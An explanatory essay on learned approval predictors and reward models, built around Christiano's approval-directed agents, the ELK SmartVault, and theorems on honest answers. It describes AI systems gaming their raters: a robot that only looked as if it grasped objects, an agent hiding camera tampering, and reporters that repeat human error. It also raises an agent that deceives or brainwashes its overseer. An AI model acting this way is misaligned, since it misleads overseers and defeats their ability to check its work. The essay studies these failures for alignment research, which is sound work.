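# What a learned approval predictor outputs on actions its human raters could not judge

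## Predicting approval, and the point where raters stop understanding

An approval predictor is a machine-learning model that learns from human ratings of actions and then estimates the rating a person would give to a new one. An AI system can use it to choose what to do by computing the predicted rating of each available action and taking the one with the highest. This is appealing mainly because human ratings are slow and expensive to collect, and a predictor lets a few of them guide a very large number of decisions. The best-known related method is the one used to train ChatGPT, in which a language model learns to write answers that get high scores from a second model trained on human choices.

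The predictor outputs a rating for any action, including actions the raters do not understand. For those actions, the rating may be close to what a rater would give after coming to understand the action, close to what a rater would give based on how it looks, or close to neither. The method extends human judgment beyond what people can check only if the predictor outputs the rating that someone who understood the action would give.

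### Hugh and Arthur

In *Approval directed agents*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes an agent, Arthur, overseen by a human, Hugh. Arthur estimates the rating Hugh would give each possible action "if he considered it at length", and takes the action with the highest expected rating. Christiano contrasts this with a goal-directed agent, which pursues some outcome of its own. If its goal is slightly wrong, a goal-directed agent has a motive to hide the fact. Christiano expects an approval-directed agent's mistakes to be milder. If Hugh is apathetic and rates superficially, Arthur behaves lackadaisically, and people notice, unless Hugh has been approving of actions that conceal the problem.

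Christiano acknowledges that this approach limits the quality of decisions. Arthur takes an action only if it looks good to both him and Hugh, so the lesser of their abilities limits every decision. If Arthur plays chess this way, he makes the moves that Hugh thinks are good. Christiano replies that the rating is hypothetical, so Arthur can estimate what Hugh would say after far more thought than a real decision could justify, or with many assistants, powerful computers and the benefit of hindsight. Hugh can also rate much smaller steps, such as how a chess program explores its tree of possible moves. These changes raise the limit by making Hugh more capable.

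How Arthur predicts Hugh's hypothetical judgment therefore matters. Christiano's easy case assumes a system that can assign a probability to any sentence in ordinary language. The designer asks it what Hugh would answer if he "understood the current situation" and had a few hours to decide, so the question explicitly includes the condition that Hugh understands.

Christiano says he is less comfortable with a harder case, in which Arthur has only a function learner, a program that takes examples of inputs with their outputs and guesses the output for a new input. Arthur keeps a probabilistic model of his own observations and of Hugh's approval. At each time step T, he takes the action *a* with the highest expected value of approval_T(*a*) and records what his sensors show next. Hugh may enter a value for any action at any time step, and Arthur updates the model. The designer cannot add the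 condition "if he understood", because the learner accepts only examples. In a later note on the post, Christiano wrote that this case most resembles how developers train neural networks end to end, so it is the relevant one for current systems.

Two of his other posts make the "if he likes" more definite. In *Concrete approval-directed agents* the system simply takes most of its actions, and with a small probability it sends one to a human operator for a score; the learner aims for the score it would get if the operator did review the action. In *Human in counterfactual loop* the system tosses a biased coin before each decision and consults a person only on heads, which in Christiano's example come up 0.001% of the time, or once in 100,000 decisions. Otherwise it acts on the answer it predicts that person would have given. One overseer could then look after a warehouse of thousands of machines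 and spend hours on a single case. (Arthur can also choose the action "consult Hugh" of his own accord.)

Christiano says that a function learner like Arthur, if clever enough, will learn that approval means "whatever Hugh will retroactively input". Rating retroactively helps somewhat, since Hugh can wait to see whether a bridge held before he rates the decision to cross it. But Arthur is still predicting the rating Hugh will enter with whatever understanding he actually has.

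### Reward models

Christiano was also the first author of *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017), which applied a closely related scheme. People watched pairs of short video clips of an agent's behavior and picked the better clip in each pair. The algorithm fitted a reward function to their choices while training the agent to score well on the current version of that function. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment.

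Developers of language models took the method over, and the fitted function now goes by the name of reward model. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the most common form, which rests on the Bradley-Terry model of preference. Every answer has a score r, and the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(A) − r(B)]))

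The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change it. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%.

Developers add a small final layer to a language model so that it outputs a single number for a question and its answer. They then train it on pairs of answers where a rater has already chosen one, adjusting the parameters to make the recorded choices as probable as possible by minimizing the average of −log P(chosen over rejected). If answer A scores 2 higher than answer B and the rater chose A, the pair contributes a loss of 0.13. If the rater chose B, the loss is 2.13, and the adjustment lowers A's score relative to B's.

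Arthur's predictor learns from Hugh's ratings, and Arthur consults it before every action. A reward model instead learns from people's choices between two answers, and developers mostly use it to train another model. These differences have little effect on what happens when raters can't judge what they are rating. Where a program can check the answer, as in much of mathematics and coding, developers can train on the result of the check instead of using a reward model. They use reward models where no such check exists, and there the human choices are the only evidence of quality the reward model gets.

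### Actions a rater cannot judge

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* presents a method for tasks in which people can recognize the desired behavior even if they cannot demonstrate it. This is an advantage over methods that need a demonstration, but it assumes that raters can recognize good behavior. An action is *judgeable* if the rater can assess its quality with the time and knowledge available, and *unjudgeable* if not. Whether an action is judgeable depends on the rater as much as on the action. A chemist can judge a synthesis route that a lawyer cannot, but she may be unable to judge it in thirty seconds. Raters can still give an unjudgeable action a number or click on one of two answers, and the Bradley-Terry formula has no term for a rater who could not tell which answer was better.

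OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* reports an early case from the 2017 work. A robot that was supposed to grasp objects learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it, and the evaluators approved. The researchers then added thick white lines to the scene as visual cues, which in effect let the evaluators judge the action. OpenAI also concedes in the post that the algorithm is only as good as the evaluator's intuition about what looks correct. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) worry about the same problem on a larger scale, where a future looks great on camera but is catastrophic.

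Steven Byrnes, who works on the alignment of brain-like AI, gave a more extreme example in 2026, in which nothing like the white lines is available. An AI that is inventing futuristic nanotechnology considers the plan of "exploring metastable covalent plasma flux resonances". The human supervisor can read the whole plan, and nobody has tampered with a camera, but the supervisor has no idea what the words mean. Byrnes raises the case as a problem of capability, because an AI that passes its thoughts through a learned copy of the supervisor seems limited to what the supervisor knows. It is also a problem of interpretation, because the learned copy will return a score for the plan, and somebody has to know what the score means.

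Raters who don't understand a proposal may approve it or reject it. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*, Christiano imagines an AI that wants to build a particle accelerator a certain way and justifies this with an inscrutable argument about physics. The overseer can approve the plan and see what happens, or refuse because he doesn't understand it. But a policy of refusing would rule out many things the AI could do. Similarly, one rater might give the nanotechnology plan a high rating because its vocabulary is impressive, while a more cautious rater gives it a low one. Each would have given the same rating whether the plan was brilliant or worthless.

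### Three ratings of the same plan

Suppose Hugh is the supervisor in Byrnes's example. There are at least three ratings that one could mean by "Hugh's approval" of the plan.

- **Naive approval** is the rating Hugh would actually give from what is visible to him, without understanding the plan.
- **The rating after hours of thought** is what he would give if he sat down with the plan for an afternoon, with no new source of knowledge.
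- **Informed approval** is the rating he would give if he understood the plan and its consequences.

For judgeable actions these mostly agree, so ratings of judgeable actions alone do little to show which of them a predictor has learned. (Christiano's later terms "intended policy" and "instrumental policy" mark a related split.)

Christiano's rule asks for long consideration, but he deliberately chooses a few hours. He thinks a very long period of reflection might change Hugh's priorities or lead him to strange conclusions, whereas a few hours at a desk stay close to real life. That seems sensible, but an afternoon is long enough to catch an arithmetic slip or get over a first impression, not to learn a new branch of physics. For the nanotechnology plan, the rating after hours of thought will probably be much closer to naive approval than to informed approval. Christiano's solution is to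 have AI assistants help Hugh evaluate the plan. *Concrete approval-directed agents* lists as its first hope that AI systems will be nearly as good at explaining their choices as at making them. If they are, Hugh will be able to judge the plan, but without such explanations the difficulty remains.

Even a rater who knows everything can teach recklessness if his ratings don't reflect how bad a bad outcome is. In Christiano's example, Arthur has to decide whether to drive across a bridge that has a 1% chance of collapsing, and he believes Hugh knows for certain whether it will. If Hugh gives 1 to whichever action is best and 0 to the other, driving has an expected rating of 0.99 and turning back has 0.01, so Arthur drives. If Hugh instead gives 0 for driving onto a bridge that collapses and, say, 0.995 for needless caution, turning back has the higher expected rating, so Arthur turns back.

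Suppose the predictor is perfect and always returns exactly the rating Hugh would enter. On the nanotechnology plan, it returns his naive approval. More data or a larger network can bring a predictor closer to Hugh's ratings, but they don't change the ratings themselves. *Human in counterfactual loop* comes close to saying this when it states that, with a strong predictor, any failure of the system is either the predictor's failure or one that human oversight would also have produced. Christiano means this as reassurance, and it is reassuring for decisions a person can evaluate. It doesn't help with actions a person can't judge, because the concern there is that human oversight itself will fail.

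Suppose 70% of raters prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one on a question they cannot check. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the scores that best fit that pair alone put the wrong answer ahead by log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. If the raters had known they could not tell and had tossed coins, the best-fitting lead would have been zero. Random error averages out over enough comparisons, but the model learns systematic error, meaning mistakes that follow a learnable pattern, as though it were quality. It will still predict well when a developer tests it on new human choices.

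Christiano made a more general version of the argument about AI systems that infer what people want from what they do. He argues that even with a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, nobody knows how to extract what the person wants. A perfectly accurate model of the human leads to "human mimicry and no farther". Doing better requires a model of the human's mistakes that specifies which parts of the behavior to ignore, and more accurate predictions don't help identify those parts. Christiano was writing about behavior in general, but the argument also applies to ratings because giving a rating is a behavior.

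Informed approval can therefore come from only two sources. Developers can change what the predictor is trained to predict, for instance by collecting ratings from people who understand the action. Or the predictor can depart from Hugh's actual ratings in a helpful way. It might learn what made actions good from the ones Hugh could judge, then apply that to actions he can't. This would be an error if the goal is to predict Hugh's ratings, because the predictor would give the nanotechnology plan a rating that Hugh would not give if asked that afternoon.

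*Approval directed agents* warns that Hugh might rate some actions highly because he does not understand them, and that an agent that maximizes his approval might find and take those actions. Christiano suggests making Arthur's internal steps of reasoning approval-directed as well, so that Arthur would not look for Hugh's errors. This may help, but Arthur would then also have to predict Hugh's approval of the internal steps, and Hugh may understand some of those steps no better than he understands the plan.

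A predictor can also depart from Hugh's ratings in unhelpful ways. *Approval directed agents* warns that agents which maximized reported approval in test cases "need not do so in general", just as humans do not reliably maximize their reproductive fitness. Christiano later withdrew that passage's conclusion, that a blind search over possible agents probably cannot yield approval-directed ones, but the warning about test cases does not depend on it. A predictor can fail in the same way. Suppose that good plans in the training data tended to be short and to resemble plans that had worked before, and that the model came to rely on those features. Its score for the nanotechnology plan would then reflect the plan's length and familiar phrases, and would not be the rating Hugh would give, either now or after a degree in physics.

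## Arguments about which rule the predictor will learn

Hugh's naive and informed approval mostly agree on actions he can judge, so a rule that predicts one fits those ratings about as well as a rule that predicts the other. Which rule the predictor learns then depends on its inductive bias, which is its tendency to learn some rules over others that fit equally well. Neural networks seem to tend to learn simple rules, but "simple" here means easy for the network to represent, which may be far from what a person would call simple. No accepted theory settles which of the two rules is easier to represent, so people who argue about it mostly imagine how each would work inside the predictor and compare the difficulty.

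### What a few ratings could confirm

Christiano was optimistic at first. In *Learn policies or goals?* he answers critics who pointed out that ratings of individual decisions are expensive, whereas evidence about human goals is plentiful. He asks the reader to imagine being an agent overseen by an alien. One simple strategy is to watch the aliens, infer from their behavior what they value (inverse reinforcement learning), and help them get it. The agent then needs only enough ratings to confirm a few hypotheses, such as "the overseer approves of actions that lead to desired outcomes". It can infer the desired outcomes mostly from observations that have nothing to do with ratings, because those outcomes are a hidden variable that would explain a great deal of human behavior. Christiano thinks a good predictor could probably guess even the hypotheses without seeing any ratings.

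If this worked for the nanotechnology plan, the predictor would output something like informed approval. It would predict what the plan does and rate it by how well the result matches what Hugh wants, even though Hugh doesn't understand plasma physics.

But the ratings equally support the rival hypothesis that Hugh approves of actions he *believes* will lead to desired outcomes. His beliefs are mostly right about actions he can judge, so the two hypotheses agree there. Human behavior in general is evidence for the rival. People take useless medicines and invest in frauds, and a learner that observed enough of this would infer that people act on their beliefs. It would then have models of what Hugh wants and what he thinks is true, and it would predict his ratings most accurately by using both. The latent-structure argument is a good reason to expect the predictor to learn Hugh's goals, but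 a weak reason to expect it to combine those goals with its own knowledge instead of his. Testing this would require raters who are wrong about how some actions turn out, and a learner with enough information to predict those outcomes more accurately.

Informed approval may be less demanding than it sounds. In *Abstract approval-direction*, Christiano imagines an AI choosing between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. To rate the choice well enough to guide the AI, a person only needs to know which box is more likely to contain the diamond given the AI's evidence. They therefore need to know what the AI knows, but not where the diamond actually is. That is still a lot to learn if the AI's plan relies on physics that only the AI has worked out. Christiano leaves open whether AI assistants could bring a person up to that level in, say, a week.

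### Honest answers and human answers

By 2021 Christiano was studying how this kind of hope could fail. He considered an AI that developers train both to do a job, such as making money, and to answer questions about the world. The training questions are only ones that people can answer reliably. Suppose the AI buys a stock because it has inferred from executives' meetings that a merger is coming. Christiano wants it to mention the merger when asked. It will if it has learned what he calls the *intended policy*, which is to answer honestly from what it knows. Under the *instrumental policy*, the AI gives whatever answer scores well in training, which in the simplest case is the answer a human would give. Both policies do well on the training questions, but they give different answers when a human would be wrong and the AI has the information to answer correctly.

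Errors in the training answers would favor the instrumental policy, but Christiano also gives reasons to expect this policy even when every answer is correct. One is that an AI that deals with people already needs the ability to predict them. It can reuse that ability to answer as a human would, but to answer honestly it may have to learn a new one, translating its own concepts into human language.

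He illustrates this with invented numbers. Suppose the AI's model of the world takes a trillion bits to specify. The rule "say what a human would say" takes another 1,000 bits, enough to identify the part of the model that describes humans. Honest translation takes another 10,000 instead, because the rule must include what words mean in terms of the AI's concepts. If each extra bit halves a rule's prior probability, the human-imitating rule starts out 2^9,000 times more probable, and no number of training questions on which both rules agree will reduce that lead.

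Christiano then looked for a way to remove the handicap. The learner would first specify half of the world model together with both answering rules, at a cost of N/2 + 11,000 bits. It would fill in the other half, including how humans behave, only in ways that make the two rules agree on the training questions. Humans who used language at random would almost never satisfy that condition. If only one in 2 to the power 10,000 of the possible human models does, the condition saves 10,000 bits, and the total is

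(N/2 + 11,000) + (N/2 − 10,000) = N + 1,000

which is the cost of human imitation alone. This only makes the contest even. To tip it toward honesty, Christiano would add questions that ordinary raters get wrong and a slower, more careful procedure gets right. The learner might then imitate the careful procedure, so he has to assume that this is harder to represent than imitating an ordinary rater. He called the full set of assumptions "somewhat-heroic" and doubted that the details would survive.

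Translation could go wrong even in an AI that has no existing machinery for predicting people. *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches* considers an AI whose internal concepts don't include "tree". The easiest way for it to translate may be to generate a video from its world model and then infer what situation, described in human terms, could have produced that video. Its answers would then be wrong whenever the video is misleading.

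### The diamond in the vault

Christiano and colleagues illustrated the problem with an AI that runs the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and actuators that protects a diamond. A predictor takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs what the camera will show next. People watch these predicted videos and judge whether the outcome looks good. A second model, the approval predictor, learns to predict their judgments. The AI then searches for the sequence of actions with the best predicted judgment.

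Many of the action sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow. One might let a thief swap the diamond for a fake, or tamper with the camera so that it keeps showing a diamond. The video would look fine and the sequence would score well. But the predictor must somehow have represented the tampering, because it correctly predicted what the camera would show once the footage no longer matched the room.

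The designers therefore add a *reporter*, which has access to the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They train it on scenes that people fully understand, such as those where a weak AI operates the vault and any tampering is obvious. They hope the reporter will keep answering correctly when the tampering is subtle.

To see what the reporter might learn, the authors suppose that the predictor and the human both reason with a Bayes net. This is a network of variables, with arrows showing which depend on which, that yields probabilities for the unseen variables once some are observed. The human's network has a variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "inside the SmartVault" and "inside a robber's pack". The predictor's network might have nothing of the kind, only a variable for each point in space recording what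 is there. Two reporters would do equally well in training:

- **The direct translator** looks through the predictor's variables, finds the diamond, and converts its position into the human's terms. It reports what the human *should* believe.
- **The human simulator** takes only the actions and the video from the predictor, and works out what a human who saw them *would* believe.

When the thief has left a convincing fake, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone and the human simulator answers that it is there. They give the same answers on the training scenes, so their training error is the same. An approval predictor could likewise learn either kind of rule, with ratings in place of answers, but the honest rule may be harder to learn in that case. It has to predict informed approval of a plan, which depends on many facts like whether the diamond is there, and on how Hugh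 would weigh them.

Better data might separate the two reporters, unless the simulated human is very thorough. Suppose the camera software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of, and a human operator exploits number 9 and labels the scene "tampered". A reporter that simulates an observer who doesn't think of number 9 is penalized for getting the scene wrong. But a reporter that simulates a person who checks all hundred gets every such scene right. That reporter still fails when the AI exploits a fact about transistors that no human knows.

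The operator could learn more physics with the help of AI assistants. The authors reply that training a network to predict something may take far fewer resources than training one that can also explain it. They compare a future version of AlphaFold, the system that predicts the shapes of proteins, with a model that could explain why a protein folds as it does. Each time the data improves, the reporter can go on imitating a person, only a better-informed one.

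A good imitation of a very well-informed person would be enough for many purposes, but Christiano and colleagues deliberately set that possibility aside. They want methods that still work for far more capable systems, so they play a game in which a "builder" proposes a training method and a "breaker" looks for any case in which it fails, however unlikely. Their counterexamples show that each method could produce a human simulator, but provide much less evidence about how often that would happen.

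### Which rule is cheaper

Imitating humans was the simpler rule under Christiano's invented numbers, but the vault example gives a reason to expect the opposite. A human simulator has to contain a whole model of how a human reasons, while a direct translator only needs a mapping between the predictor's concepts and ours. If those concepts are similar, the mapping is short, and a preference for simple rules favors the direct translator, which answers honestly.

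The disagreement comes down to whether the network already has a model of humans and how far the AI's concepts are from human ones. If the network has such a model, the simulator can reuse it, as in Christiano's example. The effect of distant concepts is illustrated by a thought experiment in which a reporter has to say how many people are in a room, using a predictor that represents the world first as solid bodies, then as molecules, then as atoms, then as fields. Translating the predictor's concepts into human ones gets more complex at every step, while simulating a human stays equally hard, so a method that worked on a modest system could fail on a stronger one.

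They also consider penalizing reporters for the amount of computation they use. A human simulator has to carry out inference in the human's network to answer even one question, whereas a direct translator can read off results the predictor has already computed. The penalty fails if the human's reasoning on the training questions takes little computation to reproduce. They still found it more promising than their other proposals and could not rule out that a clever dataset would make it work.

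Today's reward models fit the pessimistic premise fairly well. They are built on language models that have learned to predict enormous amounts of human writing, so they presumably contain a good deal of machinery for predicting people. But that writing includes textbooks, corrections and expert arguments, so a notion of "correct" may be just as readily available.

Direct evidence would come from cases that look the same to a human but differ in fact. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, a review of proposals submitted for a prize, describes two such worlds. In one the diamond is safe, and in the other a thief has taken it and hacked the camera. The camera shows the same thing in both, so a human simulator must give the same answers. A reporter that reliably answers differently is therefore not a human simulator. Researchers can run this kind of test only where they know the truth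 and the simulated human would not.

### Yudkowsky's objections

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2015), a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubted that a predictor would follow a rule as tidy as the two in the previous arguments. He accepted, "so long as nothing goes wrong", the claim that an AI which mostly predicts human answers can fail badly only if it predicts inaccurately or if the version with real human answers would fail too. But the AI might, for example, simulate a person's answers to 99 questions and consult the real person only on the hundredth. That person has not seen the earlier questions, and so may answer differently from someone who had followed the whole sequence.

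According to Christiano's reply, he also objected that the predictor could learn a mistaken theory of what Hugh values. The predictor might learn that Hugh approves of actions that maximize expected utility (the average value of an action's outcomes, weighted by their probability) but get his values slightly wrong. The theory would fit familiar actions, but it might predict that Hugh would approve of a strange action that kills him. As in the latent-structure argument, the learner infers hidden goals from behavior, but here it infers the wrong ones.

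Christiano replies that "Hugh will approve of being killed" is a comically bad prediction, which even a vague understanding of people is enough to avoid. He thinks the issue is how hard it is for a learner to notice that a prediction is bad, or at least uncertain, and he concedes that this may look easy to us only because we are humans predicting humans. In *Approval directed agents*, he suggests that even a weak reasoner can learn that Hugh tends to disapprove of actions that take control away from him.

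The reply is convincing for death and loss of control, provided that the predictor can predict them, because everyone can judge these consequences. It doesn't help with ranking two nanotechnology plans, because a prediction based on a mistaken theory of Hugh's values could put the worse plan slightly ahead without looking comical.

In a later exchange, Yudkowsky gave a more general reason to expect odd behavior. He expects a network trained to match human labels to mostly match them, but to have "weird squiggles", places where it goes badly wrong on inputs that look ordinary. He likens these to adversarial examples, inputs that someone has altered so that a network misclassifies them even though they look normal to a person. He also compares this with natural selection, which selected humans for reproductive success but produced creatures that want many other things. He does not think any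 realistic amount of extra computing power would remove the squiggles.

Christiano answered that a lot of tinkering is acceptable if researchers can do it in advance and the work doesn't keep growing as systems get larger. He put the chance that AI alignment is a problem of this kind at more than one in three, and thought Yudkowsky was over 90% confident that it is not. Both estimates are about alignment as a whole. Researchers can measure the extent of the squiggles in an approval predictor by searching for inputs on which a trained model fails. If squiggles are common, the score for an unfamiliar plan may match neither naive nor informed approval.

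The two men also disagreed about what experiments could settle. Christiano considered it an empirical question which parts of the learning problem are hard. Yudkowsky worried that the answer might not arrive in time, and that a toy model could appear to learn a concept perfectly because its test problems were the same kind as its training problems. The second worry applies to any experiment that tests an approval predictor only on new actions that raters can judge.

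### Approval of internal steps

How much a predictor's mistakes matter depends partly on whether the agent searches for them. Christiano proposes making the agent's internal steps approval-directed too, which relies on the human overseer, Hugh, not approving of a step like "search for plans that Hugh will misjudge". An action that exploits a rating error does not earn what Christiano calls "approval for approved reasons".

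*Abstract approval-direction* distinguishes two ways to choose a system's internal steps. Designers can choose every step for its effect on the approval of the final action, or they can give each step its own approval function. Christiano prefers separate functions where they are feasible, but he admits that ordinary training methods may provide only crude stand-ins for them. The system may then in effect be choosing its steps for their effect on the final rating. This is close to how developers train a neural network end to end, since nobody rates its internal computations.

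Yudkowsky doubts that people could rate the steps even if a system exposed them. A person could read a step such as "learn an intuition for Go by playing Go" but couldn't see whether the resulting intuition is sound. He thinks that much of what makes thinking intelligent happens below the level of words, where people can't inspect it. He argues that if people could check each step for properties that add up to a safe and capable system, they would already know enough to build one directly.

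So the proposal depends on Hugh being a better judge of small steps than of whole plans. That seems right for the lines of a proof but doubtful for the intuition about Go. Also, an agent that never hunts for rating errors will still come across some by accident, and the predictor will score the affected plans just as wrongly as before. To measure how much the proposal helps, researchers could give two agents the same flawed predictor, choose one agent's steps only for the final score and the other's by ratings of each step, and count how often each ends up with a plan that Hugh has misjudged.

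### Pride and an imagined judge

Byrnes, who came up with the nanotechnology example, argues that human pride already works in a similar way. He builds on a distinction drawn by fellow alignment researcher Abram Demski. An agent that tries to maximize Hugh's future approval has a reason to deceive or brainwash him. If the agent instead evaluates plans by Hugh's present approval, the plan "brainwash Hugh" gets a low score because he currently opposes it. The real Hugh can't evaluate millions of plans for the agent, so it needs a learned substitute for him.

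In Byrnes's analogy, Alex is proud of being honest because he admires someone called Hugh, who prizes honesty. Alex could win Hugh's praise by tricking him into thinking that Alex is honest. But as soon as Alex thinks of that plan, he imagines Hugh being appalled by it and drops it. Since some people do behave like this, Byrnes concludes that learned approval can guide a general intelligence's choice of plans. He doesn't know whether the idea leads to a safe design.

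The analogy gives only limited support to the idea that the predictor will learn informed approval. In the comments on his post, Byrnes points out that a string theorist might admire Jesus or a cartoon character. Neither figure could evaluate string theory, so the physicist can imagine the figure approving of honesty but has to supply the physics. An AI with a learned model of Hugh like this might well reject "hide the side effects from Hugh" in a field Hugh has never heard of, but it would need another way to judge the metastable covalent plasma flux resonances.

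A commenter also objected that if imagined approval drifts away from what is actually good, no feedback would correct it. Byrnes replied that this sort of pride grows out of a lifetime of real approval, though it is not a plan to win more of it, and that he was offering a case study, not a design. His reply explains where the imagined Hugh comes from but not what keeps him accurate. If Alex's imagined Hugh gradually comes to excuse convenient lies, the real Hugh might find out and object, unless Hugh is a fictional character. For an AI, researchers could test for such drift by taking honest and deceptive plans in fields Hugh doesn't know and comparing the predictor's ratings with the ones Hugh gives after someone explains any deception to him.

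## What can be proved from the ratings alone

Simplicity arguments address which rule a learner would favor before seeing any ratings. The ratings can also favor one rule over another, and in a simple case one can calculate by how much.

### A thousand ratings

Suppose Hugh rates 1,000 actions as good or bad, and he is able to judge all of them. He still approves 20 bad actions because their polished presentation misleads him. The informed rule predicts whether each action is good, while the naive rule predicts whether it will look good to Hugh and so accounts for the effect of polish on him.

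A standard way to compare the rules is to count the bits each needs to account for the ratings. If a rule gave a rating probability p, that rating costs −log₂(p) bits, so a confident correct prediction costs almost nothing and a coin toss costs one bit. (This is the loss that developers minimize when they fit a reward model, apart from the base of the logarithm.) The informed rule has no way to predict which 20 actions Hugh will misjudge. The best it can do is to expect him to be wrong 2% of the time, so each correct rating costs 0.029 bits and each error costs 5.64:

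980 × 0.029 + 20 × 5.64 ≈ 141 bits

Memorizing which 20 of the 1,000 ratings were wrong would take about 138 bits, barely less than the 141 bits (about 98 nats) needed without memorizing them. The naive rule predicts all 1,000 ratings, so encoding them with that rule takes almost no bits. A learner that minimizes the length of the rule plus the length of the encoded ratings will therefore choose the naive rule, unless that rule takes over 141 bits more to specify.

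Collecting more ratings of the same kind makes the informed rule less likely to be selected, because the number of bits it needs to account for the raters' errors grows with the number of ratings, while the lengths of the rules stay the same. In Christiano's invented numbers, the human-imitating rule was 9,000 bits shorter before counting errors, so errors would only widen the gap. If it were 9,000 bits *longer*, as the vault example suggests it might be, about 64,000 ratings with the same error rate would offset the difference.

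Random slips have no such effect. If nothing about the 20 actions explains why Hugh misjudged them, the naive rule can't predict the errors either, and both rules cost 141 bits. An intermediate case is that polish fools Hugh only half the time, and the 20 errors come from 40 polished bad actions. The naive rule then needs one bit for each of the 40, and its advantage shrinks to about 101 bits. If Hugh makes no errors at all, the two rules tie and the ratings provide no evidence either way. (Adding ratings of unjudgeable actions would break the tie, but in favor of the naive rule.)

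The learner could also predict the errors more simply, by keeping the informed rule and adding a short patch, "Hugh gives extra credit for polish". On the 1,000 judgeable actions, this patched rule predicts Hugh's ratings as well as the naive one. But on the nanotechnology plan, the naive rule gives the rating Hugh would give without understanding the plan, while the patched rule rates the plan on its real merits and adds something for its impressive vocabulary. The 20 errors are evidence that polish sways Hugh, but much weaker evidence about what the predictor will do when Hugh doesn't understand an action.

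The loss rewards a network for predicting Hugh's mistakes, even though real networks don't literally minimize a total number of bits. But a developer may stop training before the network has fitted the rare ones.

### Two theorems about honest answers

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, reach related conclusions without choosing any numbers. They ask whether training on feedback can guarantee honest answers from a question-answering AI like the reporter in the SmartVault. They model the situation with a causal influence diagram, a network in which arrows show what affects what. The nodes are facts about the world, the AI's decisions, and the utility that training rewards. An arrow from a variable to a decision means that the AI observes that variable when it decides.

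In one of their examples, an AI judges whether pieces of code are correct. The fact Y is whether the code is correct, the decision D is the AI's verdict, and E is the best guess of an evaluator, such as a human engineer. The utility U is 1 if D matches E and 0 otherwise. No arrow runs from Y to U, because developers cannot reward agreement with a fact they don't observe. Correctness affects the reward only through the engineer's guess. The engineer can judge the code used in training, but the AI later faces adversarial code whose failures are too subtle for the engineer to detect.

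An answer is *honest* in their sense if the AI considers it the most probable answer given what it observes. An *evaluation simulator*, which generalizes the human simulator, instead gives the answer the evaluator would believe. An agent is *robustly capable* if it behaves optimally under every shift in the distribution of the variables, such as a change in the kind of code it receives.

By Theorem 5.1, if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every robustly capable agent is an evaluation simulator. A mistake is learnable if, given what the AI observes, the most probable truth differs from the evaluator's most probable verdict.

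Much of this follows directly from the definitions. Training rewards agreement with the evaluator, and a robustly capable agent collects as much reward as it can, so it gives the wrong answer where the evaluator is predictably wrong. The claim that the agent knows better needs a proof, since otherwise its answer would be an honest mistake. The proof uses a theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt, two of the paper's co-authors, which shows that an agent that does nearly optimally under enough shifts must have learned an accurate causal model of its environment. The theorem holds for almost all environments in which the agent's decision affects only its reward and no single policy (a rule for choosing actions) is best under every distribution. The first condition holds for a predictor whose scores are only saved to a file, but not for an agent that builds whatever scores highest.

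The definition of a learnable mistake leaves out some errors that an approval predictor would pick up. Suppose polish leads Hugh to rate a bad action "good" 30% of the time. His most probable verdict on a polished bad action is still "bad", so the mistake is not learnable in the theorem's sense, and an AI that must give a single verdict does best by answering "bad". But an approval predictor outputs an expected rating, and it fits the data best if it raises that rating to reflect the 30%.

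How much the theorem implies about the nanotechnology plan depends on which definition of robust capability one uses. The main definition requires optimal behavior under all shifts, including shifts to actions nobody can judge. An agent that maximizes agreement with the evaluator even on those actions is an evaluation simulator by definition. The proof in the appendix uses a weaker definition, which requires optimal behavior only on the training distributions, and it shows only that the agent reproduces the evaluator's predictable mistakes on those distributions. The patched rule also reproduces those mistakes, but it would still rate the plan mostly on its merits. So the theorem gives good reason to think that a capable predictor won't learn pure informed approval from ratings with systematic errors, but the proof doesn't show whether the predictor will rate an unfamiliar action as Hugh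 would in his ignorance.

**Theorem 5.2** covers an evaluator who is always right during training but makes mistakes on some other distribution. If the training strategy is indifferent between agents that are robustly capable on the training distributions, it may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent. To prove this, Friedl and colleagues compare a utility function that rewards the truth with one that rewards agreement with the evaluator. The same behavior is optimal for both during training, so an agent that pursues agreement passes every test in training but gives wrong answers on the adversarial code.

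This is the tie from the thousand ratings when Hugh makes no errors. The word "may" matters because the theorem assigns no probability to either outcome. In the theorem, a strategy is indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it could output either. Assuming that a strategy is indifferent between an honest agent and a simulator therefore already implies that the simulator is a possible result.

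The abstract claims more broadly that no feedback-based strategy that depends only on behavior can guarantee an honest agent. But training that rewards only behavior need not be indifferent, because a network's inductive bias and pretraining can favor one of two rules that behave identically in training. Developers could also add the penalty on computation that Christiano and colleagues considered, or provide feedback using interpretability methods, which examine a network's internal workings. Friedl and colleagues suggest using interpretability in future work. Their own example of a strategy that is not indifferent continues training until the agent passes a threshold of capability, which separates capable agents from incapable ones but not honest agents from simulators.

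Theorem 5.2 is therefore best understood as showing that developers can't guarantee they will get the honest rule if they don't know which of several equally successful rules their training tends to find. If experiments showed that training found the honest rule in 99 of 100 comparable cases, the theorem would still be true but would matter much less.

The theorems also assume that the AI and the developers use the same variables and that every question refers clearly to one of them. Honesty is therefore hard to guarantee even when nothing needs translating. But translation is the main difficulty with honest answers in Christiano's argument, so the theorems can't help settle which rule is less demanding. They also don't cover a predictor that behaves erratically on new inputs, because they assume robust capability, which rules out Yudkowsky's "weird squiggles".

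### Raters who see only part of what happened

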